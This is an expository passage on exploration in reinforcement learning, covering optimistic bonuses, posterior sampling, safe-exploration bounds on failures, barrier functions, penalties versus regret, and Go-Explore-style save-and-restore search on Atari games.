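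The remedy is to explore more. In standard UCBVI, the bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, K. Khodadadian and Moharrami replace the logarithm with a power, K^α, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The expected regret is then at most of order H³SA(S + K^α) divided by the smallest gap in any state between the best action and the next best. A larger α raises this bound but makes extreme regret less likely, and the probability falls off as fast as in a bell curve over a wider range. A designer can therefore accept more small losses in a typical run in exchange for fewer disastrous runs. The guarantee is weak, however, when two actions are almost equally good.

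### Posterior sampling

The main alternative to optimism is *posterior sampling*, which extends a method Thompson proposed for medical trials in 1933. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it as data come in. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random from the current distribution and follows the best policy for that environment. An action that might be very good looks best in some of the draws, so the learner tries it now and then until the data rule out that possibility.

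In the corridor, suppose the learner's prior is that exactly one door at each junction leads onward, with all positions equally likely. The learner draws a guess that fits everything it has seen, so it never reopens a deadly door or tests another door once it has found the right one. On average it dies 1.5 times per junction, or 15 times in all. But the prior accounts for the fewer deaths, since an optimistic learner with the same knowledge would also stop testing a junction once it had found the way on.

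Posterior sampling often learns faster than bonus-based methods in experiments. *ReversedQ* cites tests by Tiapkin and colleagues in which a classic posterior-sampling method outperformed UCBVI, and it calls the bonuses required by theory overly conservative. Bonuses have to cover the worst case for every state and action at once, whereas a random draw rarely gives them all their best values together.

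The guarantees for posterior sampling are weaker in some respects. Azar and colleagues note that the early ones covered only the average over environments drawn from the prior, so they gave no guarantee for a particular environment that the prior made unlikely. The model-free versions that *ReversedQ* builds on have a regret bound of √(H⁵SAK), a factor of H above the lower bound. Several of the proofs also reintroduce optimism. Agrawal and Jia's version takes the best of several draws, and Tiapkin and colleagues mix their estimates in a way that imitates optimism. A defender of optimism can reasonably reply that posterior sampling is more an efficient way of applying the principle than an alternative to it, though this does not justify the size of the bonuses.

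### When the informative action looks bad

A more basic objection is that an optimistic learner takes only actions that might be the best. Sometimes a learner can learn fastest by taking an action it knows is not the best, because the result gives information about the other actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári make this argument in *The End of Optimism?* (2017) for gambling machines whose payouts depend on shared unknown quantities.

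In a small example, three machines have average rewards that depend on two unknown numbers, x and y. The average reward is x for machine A, y for machine B, and 0.99x + 0.02y for machine C. The true values are x = 1 and y = 0, so A averages 1, B averages 0 and C averages 0.99. Once the learner knows x, C could beat A only if y were above 0.5. The efficient way to rule this out is to pull B, which measures y directly.

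An optimistic learner pulls B only while y might be above 1, since otherwise B cannot be the best machine. After that it has to learn about y from C, where y has a tiny effect. Let L be the logarithm that sets the width of the confidence bounds, and let the payouts have noise of standard deviation 1. A learner that pulls B until it knows which machine is best loses about 8L points. The optimistic learner loses about 2L points on B and then pulls C about 15,000L times, losing 0.01 each time, for a total loss of about 152L. The ratio of the optimistic learner's loss to the other learner's grows without limit as C's average payout approaches A's.

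Lattimore and Szepesvári show that neither optimism nor posterior sampling can achieve the best long-run regret on such problems, and that both can be arbitrarily far from it. Their result compares algorithms on one fixed environment over a very long run. It doesn't conflict with optimism's guarantees, which concern the worst environment for a given number of episodes, where optimism does about as well as any algorithm can. In an ordinary table of states and actions, trying one action also reveals nothing about another's immediate reward, so this shortcut doesn't exist. But a designer who knows that actions share information has a good reason to consider methods other than optimism.

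The failure is worse when the learner must take a penalty to see a reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The learner starts near the left end. It always receives a coin's reward, but it sees the amount only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the learner cannot discover this without pushing it at least once.

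An optimistic learner never pushes the button. It starts with the same high estimate for both coins and a known penalty for pushing the button, so it takes the left coin, which is closer. Because it does not see the reward, its estimate stays high, and it takes the same coin in every later episode. Parisi and colleagues add that posterior sampling can fail in the same way if pushing the button is a bad action in every environment that still has nonzero posterior probability.

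Their own method separates exploring from earning reward. The learner tracks the state-action pair it has tried least often and divides the logarithm of the elapsed time by the number of times it has tried that pair. If the result exceeds a threshold, the learner goes to that state and tries that action, however poor it looks. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. They prove that this method converges to the best policy even when some rewards are hidden, provided the learner can reach every state and can observe every reward under some condition.

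Supporters of optimism can answer that the standard theory assumes the learner sees the result of each action, and Parisi and colleagues agree that an optimistic learner finds the large coin when it sees those results. The objection therefore matters more when failures are hard to detect. A robot can usually detect its own fall without a separate test. But a drug's damage to the liver may show up only in a blood test that someone has to order, and an optimistic program that counted the test only as an expense could skip it and keep prescribing the drug.

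## How many failures does it take to learn what is dangerous?

R-max dies 30 times in the corridor. A learner that is told there is one good door per junction and no reward before the end can stop testing each junction once it gets past, so it dies 15 times on average. R-max's other 15 deaths come from checking that no untried door was better. No learner with this information can average fewer than 15 deaths. The untried doors at a junction look alike until the right one turns up, so no order of trying them is better than another, and reopening a deadly door only adds a death. The standard deviation is about 3.5 deaths, so most learners that follow this plan die between 8 and 22 times.

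Learning what is dangerous is unusually easy in the corridor, because trying a door once shows what it does. But most dangerous actions fail only some of the time. A robot can cross a wet floor nine times and slip on the tenth, so surviving an action does not prove that it is safe.

### One failure per dangerous action

*Safe exploration* is the study of how to learn without doing serious damage along the way. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), all models of safe exploration face the same problem of finding out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that a learner with no prior knowledge must try some of these actions, and ask how often it must do so.

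The simplest setting is a row of K gambling machines, or arms. Each pull returns a *damage signal*, which is 1 if something went wrong and 0 otherwise. Arm a causes damage with a fixed, unknown probability μₐ, and it is unsafe if μₐ is above zero. Exposure here is the number of times the learner pulls an unsafe arm. The learner permanently drops an arm the first time that arm causes damage, and it may choose among the remaining arms by any rule.

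The learner drops an arm the first time it causes damage. Safe arms never cause damage, so the learner never drops one by mistake, and each unsafe arm can fail at most once. With M unsafe arms, the learner therefore has at most M failures, and exactly M if it keeps trying all the remaining arms.

The expected exposure follows from the argument that gave the random guesser's million attempts. An unsafe arm takes 1/μₐ pulls on average to fail for the first time, and adding up the unsafe arms gives

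expected exposure ≤ Σₐ 1/μₐ, summed over the unsafe arms.

It is an inequality because, at any given time, some unsafe arms may not have failed yet.

Suppose there are 10 arms, 3 of which are unsafe and fail one time in ten, and the learner drops an arm after its first failure. Finding all three unsafe arms takes 3 failures and an expected 30 pulls of unsafe arms. If the learner picks at random among the remaining arms, it also spends many rounds on safe ones, and the total time divides into three stages, each ending with a failure.

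| Arms left | Unsafe arms left | Chance of a failure per round | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.0300 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.0222 | 45.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0125 | 80.0 |

The total is about 158 rounds, and half of that goes on the last unsafe arm, because a random choice lands on it only once in eight rounds. In general, after i unsafe arms have gone, the average wait for the next failure is

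(1/μ) · (K − i)/(M − i) = (1/μ) · (1 + (K − M)/(M − i)).

Adding this up from i = 0 to M − 1 gives

(1/μ) · (M + (K − M)·H_M),

where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M is the M-th harmonic number. Here H₃ is 1.83, and 10 × (3 + 7 × 1.83) is 158.

Castellano and colleagues use log(M + 1) instead of H_M in their bound. The bound holds only if the logarithm is base 2, which gives 170 rounds in the example. The natural logarithm gives 127, which is below the true average and so cannot be an upper bound. This error does not affect their main claim that the expected time is finite.

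The number of failures does not depend on how often an unsafe arm fails. If the three arms failed once in a thousand pulls instead of once in ten, the learner would still have 3 failures, but the expected exposure would be 3,000 pulls of unsafe arms and the search would take about 15,800 rounds. If the damage signal detects all the harm, the number of failures is the figure that matters, because the owner pays for three repairs either way. If each pull of an unsafe arm also does some harm that the signal misses, exposure is the better guide to the total damage.

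The learner also cannot tell when it has finished, because it does not know M. An arm that has never failed may still be unsafe. If the designer knows that every unsafe arm fails at least 10% of the time, then an unsafe arm has less than a 5% chance of going 29 pulls without a failure. Without a known minimum failure rate, no number of pulls is enough to give this assurance.

Even so, this result is much better than any available for regret. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the work, uses the term "handicap" for exposure. It points out that a learner looking for the best-paying arm has to keep returning to inferior ones, and that the number of returns grows with the logarithm of the length of the run. The two problems differ because a single failure proves that an arm is not flawless, while no single payout can rule an arm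 out as the best.

A related problem called *apple tasting* shows how much the learner gains from being able to try the same thing again. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a bad apple and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes. The learner knows a class of possible rules for telling good apples from bad, one of which is correct. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that over T apples the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes is constant, grows as √T, or is proportional to T, depending on the class. The √T case would disappear if the learner also found out whether the apples it rejected were good, so the growth in mistakes in that case comes entirely from having to taste apples to learn about them. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner chooses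 which apple to judge next, which is closer to the row of arms.

### When some failures are acceptable

Discarding an arm at its first failure makes no sense if every arm fails occasionally. For example, a delivery company might accept a drone that drops one parcel in a thousand. Castellano and colleagues handle this case with a sequential test adapted from one by the statistician Abraham Wald.

The designer chooses three numbers. The first is the highest acceptable failure rate, μ₀. The second is a margin ε, and arms with failure rates of at most μ₀ − ε count as clearly safe. The third is α, the acceptable chance of dropping a clearly safe arm. The learner keeps a score for each arm, which starts at zero. After each failure it adds

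ln(μ₀ / (μ₀ − ε)),

and after each clean pull it subtracts

ln((1 − μ₀ + ε) / (1 − μ₀)).

The test drops the arm when the score, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, reaches ln(1/α). At that point the arm's record is at least 1/α times as probable at a failure rate of μ₀ as at a rate of μ₀ − ε. The test rarely drops a clearly safe arm because the records that lead to a drop have a total probability of at most 1 at the higher rate, and therefore at most α at the lower one.

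With μ₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, each failure adds 0.69 to an arm's score and each pull without a failure subtracts 0.054. The learner drops the arm when its score reaches 3.0, which takes at least five failures. If an arm fails just over 10% of the time, its score rises by an average of 0.0207 per pull. Its final score is between 3.0 and 3.69, because the last pull is always a failure and can push the score past 3.0. The learner therefore needs between 145 and 179 pulls on average to drop this arm, with about 15 to 18 failures. It drops an arm that fails half the time after about ten pulls.

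Castellano and colleagues' formula gives 146 pulls for the first arm. This is too low because the formula treats the final pull as an average one. The error is easiest to see when ε is almost as large as μ₀. The bound then falls to a single pull, although an arm that fails one time in ten takes ten pulls on average to fail once. Accounting for the overshoot corrects the bound, which stays finite.

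So a designer who tolerates some failures needs more failures to tell good arms from bad, about sixteen instead of one for a borderline arm. The learner also drops up to a fraction α of the clearly safe arms, and the test gives no guarantee for arms with failure rates between μ₀ − ε and μ₀. In simulations with 1,000 arms and a limit of 0.1, larger values of α and ε reduced exposure but made the learner drop more safe arms.

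### Dangers that show up later

In an MDP, a mistake can come several steps before the failure it causes. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The driver can no longer prevent a crash. A learner that attributes the crash only to its last action would try braking, then steering left, then steering right, and would never learn that it should have slowed down earlier.

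The 2021 paper's remedy is a table called a *barrier function*, B(s, a), with one entry for each action in each state. An entry of 0 means "presumed safe" and an entry of −∞ means "unsafe". All entries start at 0. When the learner takes action a in state s, sees the damage signal d and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′.

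The middle term is 0 if there was no damage and −∞ if there was. The last term is −∞ only if the learner has already marked every action in s′ as unsafe. The learner therefore permanently marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked.

Knowledge of danger spreads backwards from a failure, one step at a time. On a ledge with four ways down, all fatal, the learner falls four times and marks each way down as dangerous. The next time it steps onto the ledge, it marks that step too. In a simulator, it can then stop and start again somewhere else. A real robot is already on the ledge and will fall a fifth time, unless it kept a record of its earlier steps and used it to mark the step onto the ledge without taking it again.

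The *lag* L is the largest number of steps that may pass between an unsafe action and the damage it can cause. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ρ the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the learner can query any state and action in a simulator, the expected number of queries until it has marked every unsafe action is at most

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · H_SA,

again with a harmonic number in place of the paper's logarithm. The proof treats the states in layers. The first layer holds the states in which every action can cause damage at once, the next holds those in which every action can lead to the first layer, and so on. Finding the unsafe actions in each layer is then the same problem as finding the unsafe arms in a row of machines.

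With ten states, four actions, ρ = 0.1 and a lag of two, the bound is about 5,100 queries. Castellano and colleagues compare this with the number needed to find a policy within ε of the best, which is of order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). For the same environment with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that formula gives 4 million before constants and logarithms. Finding out what is dangerous takes fewer queries because the learner only has to see each danger once, while finding the best policy requires estimating values precisely. But the advantage depends on ρ. If a fatal slip has a one-in-a-million chance, the barrier learner's bound is a hundred thousand times larger.

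The bound also includes all queries, most of which do no damage. In the simulator, an action can cause damage at most once in a given state, so the number of failures is at most the number of state-action pairs that can cause damage directly. The guarantee does not apply as it stands outside a simulator, because a learner there cannot visit a state at will.

Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a room five metres square with an obstacle in the middle. Dividing position and heading into a grid gave 28,224 combinations of state and action. The learner first built its barrier over two million episodes, each ending after 100 steps or at a collision. The researchers then gave it a goal to reach. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner without the barrier reached it in 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes of training. The comparison is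 less impressive than it looks, because those 50,000 episodes do not include the two million used to build the barrier.

A table doesn't work when states vary continuously, so the 2024 paper uses a neural network instead. But the network can learn a barrier that marks every action as unsafe and still satisfy the update rule, since every action then leads to a state where all actions are marked. The learner therefore needs some known safe examples from the start. Castellano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum that fails if it drops below the horizontal, and supplied a small set of safe examples near the upright position. Their method had clearly fewer failures in training than an earlier one.

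### Dangers the policy would never meet

The barrier learner identifies every danger in the environment, including many that no sensible policy would go near. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) examines how much of this information a particular policy needs.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) builds on the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. The paper illustrates it with a toy spaceship that can be in one of five states, with stronger gravity near the ground. In state 5 the ship has crashed. In state 4 it is still in the air, but its thrusters are too weak to prevent a crash. States 1, 2 and 3 make up the viability kernel. In state 3 only one action avoids a crash, and the ship can never climb back to state 1 or 2, but it can stay up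 indefinitely.

Suppose an engineer has already written a controller, which Massiani and colleagues call the nominal policy. It completes the task but sometimes chooses actions that lead out of the viability kernel. The aim is to override it only when necessary, and then with the safe action closest to the one it chose. For example, if the controller chooses a thrust of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 0.8, and only thrusts up to 0.3 are safe, the right correction is 0.3. A learner that wrongly classified 0.4 as safe would choose it instead, because it is closer to 0.5, and would eventually crash. Wrongly classifying 0.75 as safe would do no harm, because 0.75 is farther from 0.5 than 0.3 is, so the learner would never choose it.

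The *critical set* consists of the unsafe actions, in viable states, that are at least as close to the controller's choice as the nearest safe action. In the example, it contains the thrusts above 0.3 and up to 0.7. Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint that allows the right corrections produces the right behavior in every viable state if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. The constraint need not classify other actions correctly.

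The learner can therefore explore by following the controller, corrected by its current beliefs about what is safe. If it still believes that some critical action is safe, it prefers that action to the right correction, so it tries the action and finds out. It doesn't need to explore randomly or visit distant dangers. But the condition about allowing the right corrections matters, because a learner so cautious that it has ruled out a thrust of 0.3 will settle for a smaller one and may never discover its error.

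Massiani and colleagues tried this on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and a simple linear controller. The learner had 20 episodes of at most 10 steps and started from a small region presumed safe. Over 196 samples it failed four times, the last time in episode 15. By the end it avoided failure from nearly the whole viability kernel, and its actions differed from the ideal corrections by an average of 2% of the available range. But its estimate of the set of safe actions was still 43% too small, because it had not explored safe actions that the controller did not need.

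For comparison, they replaced the controller with one that picks actions at random, which makes every unsafe action in a viable state critical. After 197 samples, the learner had mapped all but 9% of the safe set. The experiment shows that a purposeful controller leaves less to learn, but they report no failure count for this run, so we can't tell how many failures that prevents.

The main limitation is that the controller stays fixed, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its policy as it learns, and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold for each policy but leave open how many samples a changing policy needs. A learner that keeps finding better routes will keep meeting new dangers along them. An optimistic learner, which goes wherever the reward might be highest, has a large critical set for much of its training.

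### From regret to failures

The methods described so far treat danger separately from reward. The regret bounds for optimistic learners also limit the number of failures, provided that each failure reduces the reward.

Suppose each failure costs c points. Let Gₖ be the expected task reward in episode k, before penalties, and let Fₖ be the expected number of failures, so that the policy's value is Gₖ − cFₖ. Suppose also that taking risks earns no extra task reward, which means that some policy that never fails earns the highest possible task reward, G⋆. That policy is the best one, and the regret of episode k is

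V⋆ − Vₖ = (G⋆ − Gₖ) + cFₖ ≥ cFₖ.

Adding up the episodes and dividing by c gives

expected failures ≤ Regret(K)/c.

The assumption about risk is essential. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 2 extra points but fails one time in ten. With a penalty of 10 points per failure, the shortcut gains 2 points and loses 1 on average, so the best policy always takes it. A learner that does the same has zero regret but keeps failing. To prevent this, the penalty must exceed the most that a policy can gain per expected failure, which is 20 points here. If c₀ is this break-even penalty, the same argument bounds the number of failures by Regret(K)/(c − c₀) for any penalty c > c₀.

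*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about the finished policy. It covers deterministic environments where any state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within some fixed time. In these environments, there is a finite penalty above which the best policy avoids failure whenever it can, and is also the best of the safe policies. The formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the longest delay between entering such a state and failing. The factor grows with the delay and with how heavily the learner discounts the future, because a distant failure then has less effect on the learner's choices. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, it is about 194.

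*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to choose a penalty by training a single value function in which an action's safety limits how much credit it can get for task reward. The paper reports almost no violations in tests after training. As with the penalty result, the theory describes the final policy and does not bound the number of failures during learning.

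### Why a larger penalty does not remove the failures

Raising the penalty c also raises the regret. If the designer increases the penalty from 10 points to 10,000, the bound Regret(K)/c therefore does not fall by a factor of a thousand.

Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the penalty included, rewards range from −c to 1, a span of 1 + c. As Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, explain, regret scales with this span. If R(K) is the regret bound for rewards with a span of 1, the bound with the penalty is (1 + c)R(K), and therefore

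expected failures ≤ (1 + c)R(K)/c = (1 + 1/c)R(K).

If R(K) is 1,000, this gives 2,000 failures for a penalty of 1, 1,100 for a penalty of 10, and 1,010 for a penalty of 100, but never fewer than 1,000, however large the penalty.

This happens because an exploration bonus has to cover the error that bad luck can produce in an average, and one unlucky failure now moves the average much further. In the UCB example with two machines, a penalty of 99 points raises the span to 100 and the bonuses from 0.30 and 1.52 to 30 and 152. The bonus that Azar and colleagues use in MDPs grows in the same way, because it is proportional to the largest total reward possible in an episode.

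The effect on a single dangerous arm is easy to work out. Suppose it fails one time in ten and otherwise pays as well as the best arm, which never fails. Its average is 0.1c below the best, and the UCB guarantee allows it

8 ln t · ((1 + c)/(0.1c))²

pulls in t rounds. However large c becomes, this stays above 800 ln t, or about 11,000 pulls and 1,100 failures in the first million rounds. The rule that drops an arm at its first failure has one. Meanwhile, the penalty makes it harder to learn the task. For a safe arm that pays 0.1 less than the best, the gap does not grow with c but the bonuses do. A penalty of just 9 points multiplies the allowed number of pulls by 100, to 1.1 million. That is more than the whole run, so the guarantee no longer says anything about whether the learner will find the better arm.

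The two approaches differ so much because the regret guarantee has to cover cases in which the best arm also sometimes fails, while the dropping rule relies on the designer's assurance that a good arm never fails. Without that assurance, one failure is only weak evidence that an arm is bad.

No algorithm can avoid this problem in general. Hadiji and Stoltz cite a lower bound by Auer and colleagues, which shows that for any learner with K arms and T ≥ K rounds, there is some problem on which its regret is at least √(KT)/20 times the span. But they also cite work by Honda and Takemura showing that regret can still grow at the best possible logarithmic rate when rewards have a known upper limit and no lower limit. Bonuses based on the full span therefore sometimes allow for more bad luck than necessary, and a designer who wants to use large penalties would probably do better with an algorithm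 that makes use of the known upper limit.

Another option is to look for failures deliberately. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a learner that must choose among several experts, some of which give catastrophic advice on rare inputs. Catastrophes do no harm during training, because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers evaluate the advice without acting on it. If the penalty for a catastrophe reflects the real stakes, a standard algorithm needs a huge number of samples, mainly because random sampling so rarely produces dangerous inputs. The proposal is to cap the penalty and draw inputs from a guess about where catastrophes are likely. If a catastrophe occurs on one input in a million, and the guess makes that input a thousand times more common, the learner can expect to encounter it after a thousand samples instead of a million.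 The guess only has to give every dangerous input at least a fixed fraction of the weight it should have. According to the post, this may still be very hard to achieve for every expert and every input at once.

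## How do learners explore when restarting is free?

In a simulator, a learner can fail as many times as computing time allows. Optimistic learners make good use of these attempts in small environments, where they keep a separate entry for each action in each state. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so their learners use a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes in a screen and outputs an estimated value for each action. Optimism is hard to maintain in a network, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

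### Why optimism fades in a neural network

Changing one entry in a table does not change the others, so an action keeps its high starting value until the learner tries it. A network computes all its estimates from the same parameters, so an update for one screen also changes the estimates for others. In *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with ten small networks set to output about 3 everywhere. After training on a few data points, the networks gave very different outputs away from the data. A designer who starts a network with high values therefore cannot count on them staying high where the learner has not been.

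Most networks start with estimates near zero, which is pessimistic if rewards are never negative. Rashid and colleagues show the effect in a task with a single state and two actions, where left pays 0.1 and right pays 1. Whichever action the learner tries first pays more than its estimate, so the estimate rises. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate then never tries the other one. Chance differences between the starting estimates determine which action comes first, so if neither has an advantage, half of learners collect 0.1 forever. Adding an exploration bonus to the reward makes this worse, because the learner collects the bonus only for the action it has already tried.

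Their remedy is to leave the network's estimate Q alone and add the optimism when the learner chooses an action. The learner takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M,

where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that state, C sets the size of the bonus and M sets how fast it fades. With C = 1 and M = 2, both actions in the example start with a score of 1. Suppose the learner tries left and its estimate becomes 0.1. The score for left is now 0.1 + 1/4 = 0.35, while right still has a score of 1, so the learner tries right next and stays with it.

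The learner also uses these scores to estimate what the next state is worth, which draws it back to states where it has not yet tried every action. For environments small enough for a table, Rashid and colleagues prove that with M of at least 1 the method keeps the regret guarantee of the optimistic algorithm it is based on, even though every estimate starts at its lowest possible value. Without optimism in the choice of action, regret can grow in proportion to time even in simple environments.

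### Substitutes for counting

The formula still contains a count, but the exact same screen rarely appears twice. A learner with a network therefore needs an estimate of how often it has seen similar screens, called a *pseudo-count*. One approach trains a second model to estimate each screen's probability and derives the count from that. A simpler approach reduces each screen to a short code, for instance by shrinking the image, and counts the codes. The designer has to choose how much detail to keep, because too coarse a code makes a new room look like an old one, while too fine a code makes everything look new.

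Other bonuses depend on prediction error. In *random network distillation* (RND), the learner trains one network to reproduce the output of another whose parameters are random and never change. The error is small for familiar screens and large for unfamiliar ones, so it can replace a count. A related method rewards the learner for reaching states that its model of the environment failed to predict. This goes wrong when something is unpredictable by nature, such as a television showing static, which keeps causing prediction errors however long the learner watches it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases the bonus on learning progress instead of the error. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

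A designer can also train several networks on the same task and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Many learners for robot control already train two value networks, but they use the lower of the two estimates because overestimates do more damage in training than underestimates. In a 2019 post, Microsoft Research explained how using the lower estimate limits exploration. The policy concentrates around the peak of that estimate, and if the peak is an error, the learner rarely tries the distant actions that would reveal it. The researchers' algorithm, Optimistic Actor Critic, chooses exploratory actions with an upper bound computed from the two networks and keeps the lower estimate for training. Overestimates then affect which data the learner collects but never enter its value estimates directly. Optimistic Actor Critic outperformed SAC, a standard method, on a simulated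 humanoid.

If the designer knows which situations are similar, distance can replace counts. In *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022) give each state-action pair a "knownness" of 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²), where d is the distance to the nearest pair the learner has experienced and d₀ is a scale the designer sets. The learner's score for a pair is an average of the network's estimate, weighted by knownness, and the highest possible value, which gets the remaining weight. The score equals the estimate at distance zero, weights the two equally at distance d₀, and approaches the highest possible value far from all experience.

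They tested this in a maze that an ideal player crosses in about 25 steps, with a reset after 50. Learners that used bonuses from RND, a predictive model or Rashid and colleagues' formula never reached the goal in 2,000 episodes, even after extensive tuning. The distance-based learner reached it nearly 300 episodes sooner than the best earlier method for this maze, and it covered the maze in about half as many episodes. The comparison favors a distance-based method because positions in a maze have a natural measure of distance. In Atari games, two screens can differ by only a few pixels even though the player has a key in one and not in the other.

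### Saving the game

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because the player must get hundreds of actions right between rewards while avoiding skulls and long drops. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that learners without exploration bonuses scored at most 2,500 points, some after 22 billion frames of play, while the best learners with bonuses averaged about 11,500.

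They suspected that bonuses fail for two reasons. The first, which they call *detachment*, arises because bonuses run out. Suppose the start lies between two mazes, and a learner explores half of the west maze before it happens to wander into the east one. It has already used up the bonuses on the way back to the unexplored half of the west maze, so when it finishes the east maze, nothing leads it back there. The second, *derailment*, arises because learners take random actions even on the way to a place they already know. If getting there takes 100 precise actions and each has a 1% chance of being changed, the learner arrives 37% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it arrives about once in 38,000 attempts.

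Go-Explore avoids both by saving the game. It shrinks each screen to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats all screens with the same small image as one *cell*. For each cell, it stores a saved game and the best sequence of actions that led there. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that look promising, such as those it has seldom visited.
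2. Restore the saved game, with no exploration on the way.
3. Take random actions from there, and add any new cells to the archive.

In the corridor, the random guesser needs about a million attempts because it has to guess right ten times in a row, and the chances multiply. If the same player saves at each new junction and restores the latest save after a death, it keeps its progress and the waiting times at the junctions add up instead. It still forgets which doors were deadly, so it dies three times per junction on average, or 30 times in all. That equals the number for R-max, which remembers every door. Even a player that restores one of its saves at random needs at most 220 attempts on average.

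This search produces a list of actions that works in a game without randomness. In a second phase, Go-Explore trains a network to reproduce the result when the game is less predictable. Training starts near the end of the recorded run and moves the starting point back as the network learns each stretch. The 2019 version scored 43,763 points on average. When the researchers defined cells by the player's position, room, level and keys instead of by small images, the average rose to 666,474, and the best run passed 18 million.

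In *First return, then explore* (2020), a follow-up by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, Go-Explore scored 43,791 points without such knowledge of the game and 1,731,645 with it, above the human record of 1.2 million. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. Neither a standard learner nor one with a count-based bonus earned any reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the networks trained on them succeeded 99% of the time.

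Penalties can also discourage exploration. In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, many actions lose a few points and rewards are very rare, so ordinary learners end up standing still. Ecoffet and colleagues expect the same of a search-and-rescue robot whose designer penalizes damage. Early in training, exploring is much more likely to cause damage than to find a survivor, so the penalty teaches the robot not to explore. If damage in a simulator has no real consequences, the designer can leave out the penalty while the learner searches for a solution.

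### Since Go-Explore

The best recent results without knowledge of the game come from *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), which makes even more use of dying. The method runs groups of copies of the game side by side, and each copy takes between 3 and 20 mostly repeated random actions. Copies in which the player has died restart from the best survivor, the one with the highest score or, if scores are equal, the one in the least familiar state according to RND. If a whole group dies, its copies go back up to 20 saved states and try again, because a save is worthless if the player was alive but already doomed when it was made, for example in mid-fall.

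Networks trained on these runs averaged 196,312 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 101,972 on *Pitfall!*, where the maximum is about 112,000. Go-Explore without game knowledge had scored 43,791 and 6,954. Mhammedi and Cohan took the scores of rival methods from the original papers, so the amounts of computation differ. Their method also gets some help in deciding what counts as a death, since any loss of points in *Pitfall!* ends a run. But the margins are large, and their search, unlike Go-Explore's, worked in a version of the games with built-in randomness. Exploration failed when they removed the measure of unfamiliarity, so besides saved games, the search needed a form of optimism to decide which survivor to copy.

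This approach takes a lot of computing time. Each network for *Montezuma's Revenge* learned from ten searches of 400 million frames each, about two years of continuous play in total. Training the network took far more frames than the searches did.

*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) improves the choice of which save to restore. It looks for gaps surrounded by the visited area, such as a closed room, and favors saves along their edges. It found the goal in 167 of 189 small test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore. Where both succeeded, it took a median of 126,000 steps, compared with 186,000 for Go-Explore. The score on *Montezuma's Revenge* did not change, because that game has few such gaps.

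Some learners can explore difficult games without restoring saved games. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested a learner that plays a single copy of the game and always restarts from the beginning. It learns longer routines, such as crossing a room, and then chooses among these routines as well as single actions. In the detective game *Private Eye*, one routine reached a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions in a row to reach. This learner had the best results of its kind on ten difficult games, but it never achieved a positive score on *Pitfall!*, and Lintunen and Machado know of no learner with a single copy of the game that has. Mhammedi and Cohan list two learners with bonuses that scored about 7,800 and 16,200 on *Pitfall!* without restoring saves. Learners can therefore score there without saved games, but no method without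 them comes close to 100,000.

These benchmarks limit playing time but not deaths. Lintunen and Machado allow 200 million frames per game, and Carlson allows a million steps per world. A learner that dies loses only the time it takes to get back, and restoring a save removes most of that. A learner that dies ten thousand times can therefore rank above one that dies ten times, and readers cannot see the difference in the published scores.

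### How the number of tries changes the best policy

Free restarts let learners search for a good policy regardless of how often they fail along the way. They can also change which policy is best. If only the best of several tries counts, a policy that fails more often can be better.

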